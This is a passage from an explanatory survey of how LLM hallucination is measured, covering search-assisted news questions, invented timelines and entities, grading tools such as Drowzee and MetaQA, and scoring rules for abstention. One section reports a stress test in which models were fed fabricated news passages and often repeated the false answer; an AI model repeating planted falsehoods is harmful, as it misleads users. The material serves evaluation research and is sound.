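Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked their 200 questions again, this time giving each model its own company's search tool. GPT-5 mini used search on 92% of them, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 83%. Grok 4 Fast used search on 90%, and its accuracy rose from 24% to 83%. Both models used search on only 1% of a second set of questions, which asked about widely known facts.

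Mistral Small improved only from 39% to 42%, because it searched for only 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. On the other 152 questions, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. A score that counts only right answers would not reveal that its weakness was in deciding when to search. Its instructions were to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have discouraged it, but Grok received the same instructions. GPT-5 mini did not receive them because of a set-up mistake, so its high search rate is not fully comparable. The results for Gemini and Claude with search are unusable or doubtful for similar technical reasons.

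Whether the models searched depended partly on how the question was worded. Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a hint and 82% of those without, Grok on 99% and 77%, and Mistral on 34% and 2%. A tester who adds a date to make a question clear therefore also makes a search more likely. Leaving the date out makes the test harder, but the question may have more than one right answer.

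Search also makes errors in the answer key easier to see. GPT-5 mini and Grok abstained on about 12% of the questions even after searching. Some of these questions referred to "the article" without naming it, and others had a wrong answer key. One said that the second season of *Landman* premiered on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but November 18 was a Tuesday, and a model that finds the true premiere date has no correct option to choose.

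*LiveNewsBench* tests the later steps more thoroughly because its questions require information from several articles. In the standard version, a model can make five searches and open five pages. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and the number of searches allowed. Such a test measures the whole system, and a low score does not necessarily mean a high rate of hallucination, since the model may have searched badly and then admitted that it found nothing.

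#### False pages

A search can also return a page with false information. Lai and Huang tested how models handle this by giving them news-style passages, written by Gemini 3 Flash, that supported a false answer. The basic prompt warned the models that the passage might be incorrect and told them to give the answer they believed. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
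|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested only on the later events, gave the false answer 71.6% of the time. The two groups of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, but the gaps between them for o4-mini and GPT-5.1 are large enough to suggest that a model is less likely to repeat a false passage when it already knows the right answer. It can't have learned the answer in training if the event happened later. Repeating the only evidence available is a different failure from inventing an answer, although the user gets a false statement in both cases.

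Real searches return several pages with visible sources, so a model has more to compare than it had in this experiment. Still, the result helps explain the denials about Venezuela. An assistant needs some skepticism to avoid spreading hoaxes, but if it doubts every report it can't confirm from memory, it will deny real news.

Telling the models to check the passage first did not resolve this. Lai and Huang's checking prompt also made the passage the main basis for the answer. On the later events, the prompt lowered the rate of false answers by 4 to 12 percentage points for three models, made little difference for two, and raised it by 13.7 points for o4-mini. The models whose rate fell mostly abstained instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the false answer on 247 questions, but gave the right one on only 4 of them. When the passage was true, it also abstained on 290 questions that it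 had previously answered correctly.

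## Questions built on invented facts and timelines

A tester who invents the facts does not need to know what was in a model's training data. For example, no model can have learned from the web about Maria Holm and Peter Lund, two invented mayors of an invented town. If the prompt gives their terms and asks who was mayor on 1 June 2022, a date in Lund's term, the question tests whether the model can read the dates and reason with them. If the prompt gives only the town's name and asks who was mayor, the model should abstain or say that the town does not seem to exist. A model that names a mayor in the second case has made the name up, whereas a wrong answer in the first may be a misreading.

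### Parcel deliveries

The questions in *UnSeenTimeQA* are about parcels. Uddin and colleagues based them on logistics problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for programs that work out sequences of actions. Trucks and aeroplanes carry parcels between locations in several cities. A program finds a valid sequence of 25 to 33 events, such as loading a truck or flying an aeroplane, and gives each event a random duration. It can therefore compute where every parcel is at any minute. Templates turn the events into English.

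Every question asks where a parcel is. Some give the time directly ("at 10:53 PM"), some give it indirectly ("2 hours after 8:13 PM"), and some change the story, for instance by delaying a drive by 66 minutes. A parcel on the road counts as being in its truck. While someone is loading or unloading it, both the truck and the place are correct answers. The prompt states these rules, so the answer key leaves little room for dispute.

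The difficulty depends on how much the text reveals about timing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Timing in the text | Example | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 08:11 to 08:54 | 93.66 | 92.62 | 100 |
| Start and duration | from 08:11, for 43 minutes | 92.92 | 89.88 | 100 |
| Duration only, events in series | 43 minutes | 49.77 | 38.38 | 93.33 |
| Duration only, some events in parallel | 43 minutes | 42.85 | 39.66 | 84.44 |

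Three people answered 15 questions at each level, so the 84.44% probably means 38 right answers out of 45. The sample is small, but the gap between people and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

When a question gives only the durations of events, the model has to work out how much time has passed since the start. Suppose a crew starts at 8:00, loads parcel A in 30 minutes and parcel B in 45, drives for 50 minutes and unloads A in 10. If the crew does these one after another, A is delivered after 30 + 45 + 50 + 10 = 135 minutes, at 10:15. If the crew loads both parcels at once, only the longer loading time counts, and A is delivered after max(30, 45) + 50 + 10 = 105 minutes, at 9:45. At 9:50, parcel A is still in the truck in the first case and at its destination in the second.

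GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy when it had to calculate an end time from a start time and a duration, but its accuracy nearly halved when the start times were missing too. GPT-4o was told to give reasoning steps before its answer, so these failures were not caused by having to answer immediately, as some of the failures in Drowzee's tests may have been.

Uddin and colleagues sampled 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the duration-only questions, sorted them by the first mistake in the reasoning, and found that few began with an invented event or object. When events were in series, 60% of the errors began with the model leaving out a relevant event, 25% with reasoning that stopped too early, and 15% with an event or object that was not in the prompt. When events were in parallel, 70% came from overlooking that events happened at the same time, and 5% began with an invented event or object.

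Multiplying these shares by the error rates suggests that invention was the first mistake in about 8% of series questions and 3% of parallel ones. These figures leave out inventions that followed another mistake, so the share of questions with any invention may be somewhat higher. Even so, GPT-4o's 57% error rate on the parallel questions mostly reflects failures to keep track of events. The test also can't show whether a model abstains when it should, because every question has an answer.

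The models in this experiment are from 2024. Newer models that reason at length have solved puzzles about the order of 16 events, so they would probably do much better, but nobody seems to have published their scores on the parcel questions.

### Random timelines

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how familiar names can help a model. The researchers showed Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea's recent head coaches with their dates and asked who came before Pochettino. The model correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a second spell from April to June 2023. When codes such as "E5" replaced the names, it picked a coach who had left in April 2023 and was listed on the line below Pochettino. With the real names, the model may have remembered the answer. One pair of replies can't establish this, but it fits Wang and Liu's finding that models did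 worse on harder questions after the facts in a football database were altered.

Even when names are replaced, a model might guess the original people from the surrounding facts, and a made-up name may belong to somebody real, according to Fatemi and colleagues. They therefore generate whole timelines at random. A program creates a network of 5 to 30 entities, links them by relations with names like "R17", and gives each link a start and an end. A typical question is which entity was the R17 of E69 in 1932.

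GPT-4 correctly answered 89% of questions about when a relation had started or ended, but only 65% of questions about who stood in a relation in a given year. The second kind requires checking that a year falls within a period, as the question about Lund's term does, rather than just finding a date. GPT-4 did even worse, at 28%, when it had to put all the entities with a certain relation in order.

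Accuracy also varied with the kind of network. GPT-4 scored 92% on networks copied from Wikidata with the names removed, and 40% on networks that link every entity to every other. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this difference to both the shape and the size of the networks, but size alone could explain most of it. The Wikidata networks had 25 facts on average, and the fully linked ones had 620. Across all seven kinds of network, GPT-4's accuracy was almost always lower on those with more facts.

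Even the order of the facts in the prompt can change a model's score. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46% when the facts were shuffled and 74% when they were grouped by entity and sorted by date. Two tests built on invented timelines can therefore give the same model very different scores, depending on the choices the testers made when inventing them. Fatemi and colleagues tested only models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence of how current models would score.

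### Simulated document collections

Lists of coded facts don't resemble the documents that people ask models about. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) presents a more lifelike approach called RIKER. It fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations that agree with the database. An agent who arranged a lease can also appear in a sales report and an evaluation, so a question can span many documents, for example by asking how many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024.

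Some questions ask about a person who never appears in the documents, or about a detail that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The right replies are "Unknown" and "N/A". The tester can be certain that the information is missing because the invented world consists entirely of its own database. Drowzee's assumption that a missing fact is false is therefore safe in this world, although it causes errors with Wikidata.

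In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran RIKER on 35 open models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often five of them correctly answered questions about a single document, and how often they made up an answer when there was none. The column headings give the length of the document collection in tokens.

| Model | Right about one document, 32,000 | Made up an answer, 32,000 | Made up an answer, 128,000 | Made up an answer, 200,000 |
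|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.4% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.1% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |

The median model made up an answer to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions even with the shortest collection. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested made up answers to at least 10% of them. Llama 4 Maverick was almost as good as GLM 4.5 at finding facts but made up answers far more often, so a test with only answerable questions would miss most of the difference between them.

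The table shows each model's lowest rate across four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and testers often set it to zero to make results repeatable. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature led to fewer made-up answers than zero did, though the differences were usually small compared with those between models.

A different random seed produces a new set of documents, so training on published answers would help later models little. In the first study, Roig compared four such sets, and the accuracy of the best models varied by less than 2% between them. Neither study includes the leading commercial models. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor with an interest in how businesses choose models.

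### Predicted news about real people

The predictions for 2026 by Amalvy and Huang combine real names with invented events. Their dataset is called YAGO 2026. The program that learns rules from past records, TLogic, looks for patterns such as which changes tend to follow when someone leaves an organisation, and rates each rule by

confidence = (times the conditions held and the conclusion followed) / (times the conditions held).

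For each new fact, the software picked a relation, such as joining a team, and four people or organisations it could apply to. TLogic proposed the missing part of each fact, here the team, and the software kept the possible result with the highest confidence. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote up each of the 4,209 predicted facts as a short news item, for example that Jacques Jones had joined the football club K.V.C. Westerlo on 11 January 2026. It also wrote 852 longer items with two to four facts each. Of 50 longer items that Amalvy and Huang checked, 9 were not fully consistent. One of the items they print is dated 2 January but describes events of 6 to 10 January as past.

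The dataset tests whether a model can extract facts from a news item, rather than whether it can answer questions. The model has to identify the subject, relation, object and date, all of which are in the text. Amalvy and Huang compared the results with those for real facts from 2022, which Llama had written up in the same way. They used an extraction system called EDC, in which Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, extracts the facts and GPT-3.5 helps to standardise them. They also tested Mistral-7B alone.

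The facts and the dates are both unfamiliar in items about 2026, unlike in items about 2022. Amalvy and Huang swapped the years and ran the test again to separate the effects of the two. The table shows F1 scores for items with one fact.

| Facts | Year in the text | EDC | Mistral-7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2022 | 72.90 | 67.87 |
| Real | 2026 | 72.16 | 65.85 |
| Predicted | 2026 | 70.08 | 61.88 |
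| Predicted | 2022 | 70.45 | 64.72 |

EDC scored 2.82 points lower on the predicted facts than on the real ones. Changing only the year moved its score by less than a point, which could be chance, so unfamiliar dates explain at most about a quarter of the drop. For Mistral-7B alone, the drop was 5.99 points, and the dates explain between a third and a half of it. When an item contained several facts, EDC's score dropped by only 0.99 points.

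Amalvy and Huang attribute the rest of the drop to the facts being unseen. But the predicted facts may be less likely than real ones, and a model might make more errors extracting a surprising transfer than an expected one. Real events of 2026 would be a good control, because they can't be in Mistral-7B's training data either. If the model extracts them as well as the facts from 2022, the rest of the drop is due to the predictions being unlikely.

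The real names make the items more natural but create risks. A prediction could come true. A later model could also train on the dataset, which is public and looks like news, and learn false statements about real people.

### Things that do not exist

The tests described so far give the model the invented facts. *HalluLens* instead asks about invented things without supplying any facts about them. It uses two sets of names. For the first, Bang and colleagues mixed parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to get names like "Penapis lusitanica", and kept those missing from a reference database. For the second, they had language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and checked the names with a web search. Models often recognise names they made up themselves, so two models proposed names and a third combined them.

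The tester then asks for information about the thing as if it existed. The table shows how often some of the 13 models also treated it as real. The last column, from another part of *HalluLens*, shows how often each model declined to answer questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Model | Accepted a mixed name | Accepted a made-up business, event or product | Declined an answerable question |
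|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the others. A Latin species name with familiar parts is probably easier to believe, and most people couldn't tell that it is false either. A few of the names may be real, because the species database has only about 145,000 records, while biologists have described well over a million species.

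The two models with the lowest acceptance rates also declined most of the answerable questions, so they succeeded partly by declining questions in general. This tendency doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude 3 Sonnet declined answerable questions as often as Llama 3.1 405B but accepted five times as many mixed names.

The wording of the question also matters. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only phrases that never occur in a public collection of over two trillion tokens of text. They then asked 21 models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when or where it originated. The table shows how often five of the models failed to abstain.

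| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely claimed that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it explained the meaning of more than a third of them. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, and many models answer as if it does. Asking for a date presupposes this too, but most of these models were less likely to make up a date, perhaps because a date is a more specific claim than a definition. The pattern is weaker for names of events and organisations. Gemini 2.5 Pro affirmed the existence of 29% of those and gave a date for 33%.

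Jung and Gonen treat any information about a non-existent term as a hallucination, which is too strict for some of their examples, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase even if nobody had written it before. On the other hand, when the researchers read 64 abstentions, they found false statements about related things in 17% of them.

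### Whether the results carry over to real facts

The main objection to invented questions is that they leave out what makes real facts difficult. Real mayors change while old web pages stay online, and a well-known name can crowd out a lesser-known one. Invented parcels and coded entities have neither problem. In *TIME*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests of reasoning about time for neglecting dense information, fast-changing events and the complicated dependencies in social interactions. Their benchmark draws on Wikipedia-style facts, news and dialogues.

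Roig considers success on RIKER's simulated documents necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones. It may not even be necessary, because the example of the Chelsea coaches suggests that a model can answer a question about familiar people correctly and fail the same question about strangers. Invented facts resemble a company's private records more than they resemble famous events, so a poor score on them is a serious warning for someone who wants to query leases, but less so for someone who asks about presidents.

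Two experiments address the objection for questions about non-existent things, and their results seem at first to disagree. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on real ones that occur at most 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the two rates had a correlation of 0.755, while the correlation between abstention on invented and common concepts was 0.322. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones.

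*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same questions about made-up artworks and research papers and about obscure real ones. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items but gave false answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.

Both results can be true, because two rates can be correlated and still differ in level. If every model abstained 30 percentage points less often on rare things than on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect, but the invented questions would still make all the models look too reliable. Invented names are therefore reasonable for comparing models but poor for estimating how often a model will be wrong about obscure real facts, since a model may abstain on an invented town and still name the wrong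 mayor of a small real one.

Invented facts give testers more control than real ones. A question about recent news can have an old answer, a question derived from a database can be flawed because the database is incomplete, and no available test can reliably show that a model has never read a fact. A random timeline avoids all three problems. It also lets testers change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible with historical events. Uddin and colleagues did this when they removed the start times.

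Inventing the facts keeps a model from having seen the answers in training, but it can still have practiced the type of question. The *UnSeenTimeQA* generator is public, so developers can train models on similar parcel puzzles without using the ones in the test. Abbood and colleagues found that training on one benchmark about time raises scores on that benchmark but hardly raises them on another. A high score on invented timelines can therefore come from practice with the format.

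Testers could measure how much using invented facts changes a model's performance by pairing each real timeline with an invented one of the same structure. For example, they could pair a real list of a town's mayors with a copy that changes the names and moves every date by the same number of years. If a model does better on the real list when both are in the prompt, familiarity is helping it. If it does worse, it may be relying on outdated training data instead of the text. Testers would need many such pairs and would have to check that the invented names don't belong to real mayors.

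## Deciding whether a wrong answer is a hallucination

All five methods give the tester a question and a reference answer. When a response doesn't match that answer, the model may have invented a fact, given an outdated one, drawn a wrong conclusion from true facts or misread the question. The reference answer may also be wrong. Which of the model's errors count as hallucinations depends on the definition used.

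### Five kinds of failure

| Response | False or unsupported? | Hallucination according to *HalluLens*? | Mark if only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, justified with an invented biography | Yes | Yes | Right |
| "Holm" as the current mayor, from outdated text | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Right dates for Ben 10, but the conclusion that 2005 to 2008 falls within 2001 to 2003 | Yes | Probably | Wrong |
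| A true answer that the passage in the prompt does not support | True, but unsupported by the passage | Yes | Wrong |
| "India" as the most populous country, when the answer key has China | No | No | Wrong |

Llama 2 7B invented a biography in its answer about General Karbyshev and Louis Bernacchi. Its verdict was right, but it also made up sources. Li and colleagues show that it attributed a false birth year for the general, 1960, to The Moscow Times, and then reasoned that a man born in 1960 was alive during the Second World War. A test that grades only the "yes" or "no" would give this response full marks, which is a good reason to grade the explanation too. TDBench checks the dates behind an answer for the same reason.

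Outdated answers are harder to classify when the model says how old its information is. "In January 2021, the mayor was Maria Holm" is true, so it isn't a hallucination by either definition. A grading program that searches the response for "Lund" will still mark it wrong.

Li and colleagues count faulty inference, such as the Ben 10 answer, as hallucination. It seems best to do the same, because the user receives a false statement whether the model had the dates wrong or reasoned badly from correct ones. It also seems best to record the cause separately, because one can object that the two errors need different remedies. Giving a model the dates helps if it had them wrong, but Claude 3.5 already had them right.

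GPT-4o probably misread a passage in an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes a tool for metamorphic testing. According to the passage, the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which geological features glaciers form. The prompt told GPT-4o to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. It wrote "unknown" for the original input, but "cirque" when the tool added random spaces. Cho and colleagues call the second answer wrong because, they write, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve cirques, so the answer is true. It is a hallucination because the passage doesn't support it, which makes it input-conflicting and not fact-conflicting.

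Errors in the answer key are common even in well-known tests. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, checked all 817 questions in TruthfulQA and had to update the answers to 238 of them, or 29%. They added cities including Chicago and Dallas to the answers for a question about which cities get more rain than Seattle. Both get about as much rain as Seattle, so even the corrected answer may depend on which years of weather records one uses.

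Four checks will usually reveal why an answer was marked wrong:

1. Look up the reference answer again in a source that covers the date in the question.
2. Give the question and the relevant facts to several people. If they disagree about the answer, the question is unclear.
3. Ask the model for each fact separately. A false reply that used to be true points to outdated knowledge. If it was never true, the model made it up or learned a falsehood.
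4. Put the true facts in the prompt and ask again in plainer words. If the model still fails, the problem is probably its reasoning.

Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of responses, so large tests depend on automatic grading.

### How Drowzee grades a response

Drowzee compares the facts in a model's explanation with the facts in its database:

1. If the model declines to answer, Drowzee counts the response as correct.
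2. Otherwise, it extracts fact triples from the explanation. A program called StanfordOpenIE does most of this, and GPT-4 or GPT-4o handles complicated responses.
3. It turns the triples into a graph, in which the entities are nodes and the relations are edges between them. It builds a reference graph from the database facts behind the question.
4. It compares the edges of the two graphs, and then the nodes, using Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B, this is J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together. Synonyms count as the same item.
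5. If either score is below 0.8, it flags the response as a hallucination. A low edge score means faulty inference and a low node score means false knowledge.

The 2024 version of the prompt has a sample question about whether any film directed by James Cameron came out while Barack Obama was president. Suppose the reference graph has three edges: Obama was president from 2009 to 2017, Cameron directed Avatar, and Avatar came out in 2009. A model lists all three facts and adds that Cameron comes from Canada. Everything it wrote is true, but its edge score is

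3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75,

so Drowzee flags the response. The node score is 5/6, or about 0.83, because Canada is the only new entity. With only the edge score too low, Drowzee would classify the response as faulty inference, although the inference is sound. The sample answer in the prompt even encourages such additions, since it mentions that Cameron also made Titanic and Terminator 2.

If the reference graph has n edges, a response can add at most n/4 true ones without its score dropping below 0.8. If the graph has fewer than four edges, adding even one true edge lowers the score below 0.8. With larger graphs, a response that contains a false fact can pass. Replacing one of n true facts with a false one gives a score of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 0.8 when n is 9, so an explanation with eight true facts and one false one could pass.

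Some false explanations might get a perfect score. The 2024 paper treats two edges as identical if their relations are the same or synonymous, and it compares the entities separately. Karbyshev died in 1945 and Bernacchi in 1942. If a response swapped the two years, it would still contain the same relation and entities as the reference graph, so the method, taken literally, would find no difference.

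The published algorithm also uses the verdict only to detect refusals. With this algorithm, Drowzee could catch Mistral-7B's wrong conclusion about the 1874 Canadian election only if it extracted the conclusion as another triple. Li and colleagues do count the response as a hallucination, so their software may do more than the published algorithm.

Li and colleagues also use 0.8 as the threshold for treating two triples as equivalent. They convert phrases into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how similar the vectors are. This similarity is a different quantity from the overlap between two graphs, and there is no obvious reason why the same threshold should suit both. Comparing vectors is also risky for questions about time, because phrases such as "born in 1960" and "born in 1880" tend to have similar vectors.

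### The evidence that the grading works

Both Drowzee papers put the reliability of this grading at 99.6%. To choose the cut, Li and colleagues took 30 responses from each of nine subject areas and found that 0.8 classified all 270 correctly. They then used Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, this rule estimates the chance of success in the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (270 + 1) / (270 + 2) ≈ 0.996.

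The cut was chosen to fit the same 270 responses it was evaluated on, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Even classifying 270 out of 270 new responses correctly would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 98.9%. The papers also interpret the 99.6% as the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations. At the hallucination rates they report, only about 65 to 160 of the 270 responses would have been flagged, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than the full sample size suggests.

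The 2024 paper also compares grading methods on 100 cases that people had already verified by hand. Drowzee graded all 100 correctly. FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and looks each one up, got 97 right, and the grading methods of three other tests got between 82 and 89. The difference between 100 and 97 could easily be chance. Li and colleagues do not say whether these cases overlap with the ones they used to choose the cut.

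A perfect record is also hard to reconcile with the Cameron example, since models often mention true facts that a question doesn't require. Perhaps the software discards irrelevant triples before it compares the graphs, but neither paper describes this step. For a convincing validation, people would grade a few hundred new responses without seeing Drowzee's scores, and report false alarms and missed hallucinations separately.

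The division into faulty inference and false knowledge is much less certain. The algorithm assigns these labels from the two scores, but Li and colleagues write that GPT-4 did the sorting, and it was right only about 71% of the time. They conclude that weak reasoning is the greater threat because faulty inference was more common, at about 50% to 42%. But the true shares would be equal if GPT-4 wrongly labelled four more cases in every hundred as faulty inference than as false knowledge. With 29 errors in every hundred, that is quite possible.

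### Looking for inconsistency

Drowzee can only grade answers about facts in its database. Other methods look for contradictions between a model's own responses, so they don't need a reference answer.

SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times and compares the replies. This exposes a model that guesses differently each time, but not one that keeps repeating the same falsehood. Yang and colleagues tried to improve on it with a method called MetaQA. The model first gives a short answer. It then writes several rewordings of the answer and several negations of it, and judges separately whether each is true. If the answer is right, the model should accept the rewordings and reject the negations. The hallucination score is

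S = (wrong judgements + ½ × "not sure" replies) / (all rewordings and negations),

where a wrong judgement means that the model rejects a rewording or accepts a negation. MetaQA flags an answer if S is at least 0.5.

In one example, a model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, which is a myth. It repeated the myth when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a hallucination score of only 0.2. When the model was asked to judge rewordings such as "On average, humans use approximately 10% of their brain capacity", it rejected them, and MetaQA's score was 0.75. The model may have been trained on many pages that debunk the claim and drawn on them when asked to judge it.

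Yang and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of questions, including 155 from FreshQA dated before 2023. On average, MetaQA caught 50% of GPT-4o's hallucinations, compared with 31% for SelfCheckGPT. About 70% of the answers MetaQA flagged were hallucinations, compared with 63% for SelfCheckGPT. With GPT-3.5, MetaQA used about 16 times as many tokens as just answering the question.

Some of MetaQA's errors come from faulty negations. One supposed negation of the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains was that humans typically leave 90% of their brains unused, which restates the myth. A model that consistently affirmed the myth would also affirm this sentence, and MetaQA would count that as a contradiction.

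#### Consistent falsehoods

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the study behind Terragni's 560,000 metamorphic tests, provides the best evidence on what consistency checks miss. It used questions that already had answer keys to measure how often a model was consistent but wrong. The table shows approximate shares of all tests.

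| Answer to the original question | Consistent after the change | Inconsistent after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests. The consistency check raised an alarm in only 10 of those 37, so it missed almost three quarters of the wrong answers, and about seven in eight when the question was about a supplied passage. These figures are rough because a program compared the answers with the key and will have marked some correct answers wrong for their wording. In another 11% of tests, the check raised an alarm although the original answer was right. Some of these alarms exposed errors in the answer to the changed question that an ordinary test would not have found.

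This weakness matters a great deal for questions about time. Someone who asks in ten different ways who the mayor is may get "Maria Holm" ten times because the model has read that name on many old pages. The false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal found models learning in post-training could be just as stable. Consistency checks are good at detecting guesses but poor at detecting learned falsehoods, including outdated facts.

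A tester can make the check more sensitive by changing the date as well as the wording. If one answer gives March 2021 as the date Lund took office as mayor and another gives Holm as the mayor in 2022, the tester can see that they conflict without a reference answer. A model with no training data about Lund will still pass if it answers "Holm" for every date.

#### False alarms

Only around 62% of the violations that Terragni's group checked by hand were real faults. The share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and the change. Many false alarms were due to changes that went too far. For example, the tool misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still expected the same answer.

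Other false alarms arose when the tool treated two acceptable answers as different. It counts answers as equivalent if their vectors have a similarity of at least 0.8, the same threshold that Drowzee uses for triples. In 31% of the false alarms on questions about a passage, the model had declined to answer both times but in different words, such as "unknown" and a longer phrase. On a question about the relation between Charles I and Charles II, both "son" and "successor" were correct.

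Changes to dates and time words need special care because they don't always change the correct answer. In one of the 191 possible relations that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier research, "before" and "after" are swapped and the answer should change. But Peter Lund was mayor both before and after 1 June 2022, because his term included that date, so the correct answer to both questions is yes. A tester who used this relation without checking the dates would count two correct answers as a fault.

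Whether a test fails also depends partly on chance. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests until each had ten results. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 62% failed more than half the time. Testers should therefore repeat a failed test before investigating it. Terragni recommends running such tests whenever a model or prompt changes and checking whether the failure rate changes. This is sensible because many of the false alarms will occur in both versions, so they will affect the comparison less than they affect either version's failure rate.

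### How to score an abstention

A test has to score "I don't know" even though it is not a hallucination. Drowzee counts it as correct, so a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Plain accuracy treats it like a wrong answer, which creates an incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues describe. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive in four of the most popular benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. A new scoring rule would directly change what models learn only if developers also train on the benchmark, as some do with GSM8K.

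The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions. It assumes that Drowzee flags exactly the wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Drowzee's hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Each of the three scoring methods puts a different model first. The last column subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the size of that penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

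p − k(1 − p).

This is better than abstaining if it is greater than zero, which means p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k / (1 + k).

Without a penalty (k = 0), answering raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. The threshold rises to 50% if k is 1, 75% if k is 3, and 90% if k is 9. A model can follow the rule only if the prompt states the penalty and the model can realistically estimate its chance of being right. GPT-5 may not be able to do so, since it wrongly claimed not to know the answers to the economic questions.

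The penalty needed to discourage guessing depends on the question's format. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, abstaining never scores better on average than giving that answer. A test like Drowzee's would need a larger penalty. With four options, the penalty has to exceed a third of a point for blind guessing to lose points on average.

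### Results on a test that penalises wrong answers

The most closely watched test of this kind is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Most questions ask for a name, number or date, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

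A program wrote the questions and removed or repaired the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a case that the Privy Council, a British court, decided in 2020. Another language model grades the answers and can mark one partially correct, such as "25" when the exact figure is 24.8.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

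index = 100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions),

which corresponds to k = 1. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right).

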